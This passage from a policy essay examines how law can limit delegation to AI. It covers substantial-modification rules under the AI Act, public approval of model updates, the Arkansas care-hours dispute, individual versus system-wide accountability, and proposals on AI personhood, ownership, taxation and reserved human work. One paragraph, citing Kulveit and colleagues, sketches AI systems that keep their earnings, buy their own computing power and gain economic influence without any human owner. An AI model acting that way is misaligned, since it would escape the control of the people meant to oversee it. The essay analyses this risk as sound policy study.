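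Under the AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*). But *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows that this term is unclear. In one example, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants. The supplier might replace the underlying model, or the retailer might retrain it on recent applications or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Any of these changes could alter who gets an interview, yet none is clearly a substantial modification. Whether a change counts as one depends largely on whether the provider anticipated it in its first assessment.

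Linked systems make this harder. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates a patient's surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. A routine update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second.

Even a substantial modification to the benefits agency's system might not require an outside assessment. For most Annex III uses, including benefits, the provider carries out the assessment itself under Article 43 as adopted in 2024. A stricter model could pass if it was accurate and didn't discriminate, without anyone having to ask whether the public wanted a stricter hardship scheme.

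A minister could also make an agency stricter with a single memo if people made all its decisions, and no AI law would prevent this. But unlike the supplier's update, the memo would work only if caseworkers read and applied it, and some might object, call their union or talk to a journalist.

### If the public had to approve updates

Suppose an elected committee had to approve in public any update that would change the approval rate by more than one percentage point before the agency could install it, and everything else stayed the same. The agency would run the old and new versions on last year's claims, find the difference before it refused anyone, and publish which groups would lose. The committee could accept the update, reject it or ask for a version that treats irregular earnings as before. Reviewers would work as they did before, but people answerable to voters would have chosen the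 policy.

Green proposed democratic approval before an agency adopts an algorithm, and this rule would extend the idea to later changes. Five updates that each lowered the rate by 0.9 points would all fall below a one-point threshold but together lower it by 4.5 points, so the rule should require the agency to compare each update with the last version the committee approved. Waiting for approval could also harm applicants. If the new version would correct 2,000 wrong refusals a year, a three-month delay would leave about 500 people without money they should have received.

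A dispute in Arkansas shows both the benefits and drawbacks of public approval. In 2016 the state's human services department began using an algorithm to allocate hours of home care to disabled people, which nurses had previously had discretion over. Recipients who sued alleged that the algorithm cut their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* on Justia.

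Individual appeals achieved very little. According to a legislator quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Lawmakers rebuff rules on care hours* (2018), 281 people appealed over two years and nine succeeded. A disability rights lawyer said people could win only by showing that the department had given inadequate notice or that a nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. The appeals checked whether the department had applied the formula correctly but did not review the formula itself.

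The lawsuit stopped the formula for all 8,800 people in the programme. In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using it because the department had never properly adopted the rules behind it. The department had to take the rules to state legislators, and in September two committees recommended against them after hearing from recipients. By then, 4,280 people were waiting for a first allocation or an overdue reassessment, and some had moved into institutions. The department said the federal government had approved no other method, which the recipients' lawyers disputed.

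Officials can also get around an approval requirement. The department obtained an emergency rule, and the state's chief justice wrote in a dissent that it "appears to have circumvented" the judge's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

### How individual rules might protect everyone

The best argument for individual rights is that one successful case can change a whole system, and the Arkansas lawsuit supports it. *SCHUFA* changed an industry by bringing credit agencies within Article 22. But the Arkansas department lost because it had skipped a procedure, and a department that follows the procedure can keep an unpopular formula.

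Individual rules also create records. The fictional agency's logs and refusal letters would contain nearly everything needed to discover the five-point fall, but someone with access to all of them would have to add up the results. Requiring the agency to publish its monthly approval rate for each version of the model would cost very little and make the change visible.

A third argument is that oversight keeps trained people in post and raises the cost of full delegation, but an oversight rule can still leave an agency with most of the savings from automation. Suppose a caseworker's time costs 30 euros an hour. A claim that takes three hours to decide from scratch costs 90 euros, while a ten-minute review costs 5. For 100,000 claims, excluding the price of the software, the agency would pay 9 million euros for full decisions or 500,000 euros for reviews. The rule would stop it from saving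 the last 500,000 euros, but it would still save 8.5 million, or 94 per cent of the original cost.

The remaining reviewers are still worth having, because they can refuse to cooperate with something outrageous and know enough to warn the public about it. But about ten reviewers have much less influence over the agency than the 188 caseworkers they replace.

### The burden on individuals

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that a right to an explanation puts people in control of algorithms. They compare it with online consent, which is supposed to give people control of their data even though few read privacy policies and nobody can negotiate them. Explanations could also fail to give people control, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use them. They think explanations may be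 even worse than consent, since a poor explanation gives little control even to an expert.

Individual choices may not add up to collective control. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances, so someone who dislikes a model's inferences might try to withdraw her data from it. But models learn from patterns across many people, so one person's withdrawal will probably change nothing. A large group would have to withdraw together. Edwards and Veale imagine someone whose fitness tracker data has been linked to a rare illness trying to persuade everyone in the same position to join her, which would be very hard to organise and might reveal who had the illness.

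Some harms don't fit an individual right. In 2013 the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names associated with different racial groups and looked at the adverts Google's system delivered. On one of the two websites she studied, a name associated with Black people was 25 per cent more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. The clearest effect was on Black people as a group, and Edwards and Veale doubt that seeing such an advert counts as a significant decision about any one person.

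Better AI may weaken the objection about time and expertise, because an assistant can now write an appeal in minutes. The fictional agency refuses 35,000 claims a year after the update. If 2 per cent of refused claimants appeal and each appeal takes the agency an hour, it needs 700 hours a year. If AI assistants raise the figure to 20 per cent, it needs 7,000 hours, or more than four full-time staff. That would give claimants some collective leverage even if they never coordinated, but it would also give the agency a strong reason to automate its appeals.

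Two other objections concern the organisations. Article 22's exceptions for consent and contracts let companies automate many decisions, and Edwards and Veale point out that employers and insurers can pressure people to consent. Competition also rewards companies for doing the minimum. If two banks comply with the same oversight rule, but one spends ten minutes on each review and the other spends two, the second pays a fifth as much for reviewing. A minimum review time would remove that advantage within a market. The benefits agency has no competitors, but its finance ministry may also press it to do the minimum.

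### Combining individual rights with system-wide accountability

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, replies that it is a mistake to choose between individual rights and regulation of whole systems. She identifies three reasons to regulate algorithmic decisions:

- *Dignity*: people deserve treatment as individuals, with some say in what happens to them.
- *Justification*: a decision should rest on reasons that are legitimate.
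- *Consequences*: regulation should prevent errors, bias and other harm.

Audits and technical standards can reduce errors, but they don't give a hearing to someone whose claim was refused. A hearing is a way to show that person respect, but it is a poor way to find bias across 100,000 cases. Kaminski therefore wants individual rights alongside regulation in which public authorities and companies work together. People can also notice relevant facts that a system ignores, such as a speeding driver being on the way to a hospital.

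Kaminski regards the GDPR as a combined system of this kind, but one with a serious gap. Companies deal mostly with regulators, and the public and affected groups have little role. Journalists and campaign groups therefore have to combine individual disclosures into what she calls "politically effective group narratives". She acknowledges that this takes a lot of time, money and coordination. The Uber drivers' cases show that it is possible but can take years.

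Gillis and Simons focus more on the system, arguing in *Explanation < Justification* (2019) that information about single decisions won't help people understand the system that makes them. They define an institution as accountable if it must justify its conduct to someone who can sanction it when the justification is inadequate. In the fictional agency, nobody has that role for the update until the elected committee gets it.

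Gillis and Simons add that a king who fears rebellion isn't accountable, because he owes his subjects no reasons. That is correct as a definition of accountability, but the king's fear still matters. Subjects he needs can make him give reasons, and they may struggle to keep their right to reasons if he can manage without them.

The combined approach answers most of Edwards and Veale's objection, since a regulator can act for people who have no time to complain. It would probably also catch the agency's update if someone had to publish and defend the new approval rate. But Kaminski aims to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and an agency could satisfy all three of her concerns while employing ten reviewers and no caseworkers. Individual and system-wide accountability can therefore together provide control over how an institution uses AI without preserving its ability to operate without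 AI.

### Denying AI legal personhood

Some proposals would limit delegation more directly. Several American states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person, meaning a human being, company or other entity that can hold legal rights and duties. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

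The main practical benefit of denying AI systems legal personhood is that a company can't blame its system and leave victims to sue software with no money. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. These rules help keep a human or a company answerable for what AI does.

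Their main weakness as a limit on delegation is that AI can do people's work without legal personhood. They would change nothing at the benefits agency, where the model already operates without any rights.

An article in The Regulatory Review objects that some of the laws and bills also declare that AI isn't conscious, and that none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. In one survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. If they do, these laws could deny protection to beings that deserve it. The article suggests that legislatures should have to renew the laws after ten years, or reconsider them if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has changed. Either option would keep liability with people in the meantime, so legislators would seem to lose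 little.

### Limits on AI ownership and management

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. They worry that some systems might in effect own themselves. A system that kept its earnings could pay for its own computing power, invest the rest and gain economic influence without any human owner.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that was still in a House committee in April 2026, would bar AI systems from owning land, bank accounts or intellectual property, and would void any appointment of one as a company's director or manager. Owners would also have to maintain proper oversight of systems that could affect people's welfare, and couldn't escape liability just by calling a system "aligned".

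Such a rule would prevent little of value today because AI systems rarely need to own anything. It could prevent more if they learn to run useful businesses for which no human wants to take responsibility. But people can easily comply with it while delegating every decision to AI. The Ohio bill lets a corporation own an AI system, so the assets could belong to a company whose human directors approve whatever the system recommends. The AI would then decide how to use assets that people own on paper.

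### Taxing AI revenue

Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI. These taxes could make human work more competitive, and governments could use the proceeds to support people or subsidise their work in important sectors.

At the benefits agency, the first effect would be tiny. Suppose the supplier charges 2 euros per claim, and a 50 per cent tax on its revenue leads it to charge 4. Each claim, including the ten-minute review, then costs 9 euros instead of 7, still a tenth of the 90 euros it costs to have a caseworker handle it. The tax raises 200,000 euros a year, enough to employ about four caseworkers. A tax high enough to make the agency choose caseworkers would also stop many uses of AI that benefit everyone.

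Taxing AI and distributing the money may protect people's income better than their influence, and could even reduce their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes a government less dependent on its citizens and makes them more dependent on it. That is a good reason to worry about who controls the payments, but it doesn't justify leaving people without an income.

### Reserving work for people

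Of these proposals, reserving work for people limits delegation most directly. Germany's ban on automated discretion and the French rule on court decisions already do this to some extent. California added several examples on 30 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Employers may not rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and lawyers may not fully hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Doctors must be able to use their own judgement when AI tools contribute to patient care. Public comments at local government meetings must come from real people.

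The last of these protects explicit influence, because thousands of AI-generated comments could drown out the residents. The first two have the usual weakness, since a manager who reads an AI's recommendation before signing a dismissal hasn't relied "only" on AI, and a lawyer who edits a brief hasn't "fully" handed it over. Another of the new laws requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. It may prove more useful than it looks, because the disclosures would provide some evidence of how far delegation has gone.

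A stricter reservation would do people more harm. Suppose the agency's AI system would get 3 per cent of claims wrong on its own and caseworkers 5 per cent. Giving all 100,000 claims back to caseworkers would then cause 2,000 more wrong decisions a year, as well as longer waits and much higher costs. A claimant who can't pay her rent is no better off if a human made the mistake. Edwards and Veale cite legal scholars who suggest that, if machines become demonstrably fairer, people should be able to appeal from a human to a machine.

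The agency could instead choose 10,000 claims at random each year and have caseworkers decide them from scratch, without seeing the AI's recommendation. This would take about 19 caseworkers, cost 900,000 euros and produce roughly 200 more wrong decisions than if AI decided those claims. The agency would keep people who know how to assess a claim and could train others, and it would have an independent standard for checking its other decisions. After the January update, these caseworkers would still be approving about 70 per cent of claims while the rest of the agency approved 65 per cent, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

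Nineteen caseworkers couldn't run the whole service if the AI system had to stop, but the agency could rebuild it much faster with them than without them. The main objection is that 10,000 people would get a slightly less reliable decision for the sake of everyone else. The AI system could catch many of the caseworkers' mistakes by checking each decision after it is recorded.

The sample would also look more wasteful as AI improved. If the system's error rate fell to 1 per cent, the same 10,000 claims would produce about 400 extra mistakes without that second check, and the pressure to end the arrangement would grow. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries accept drawbacks like these, people may have the least influence in the most powerful economies. A benefits agency is less exposed to foreign competition than a bank or a software company, so public services are probably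 the easiest place to begin.
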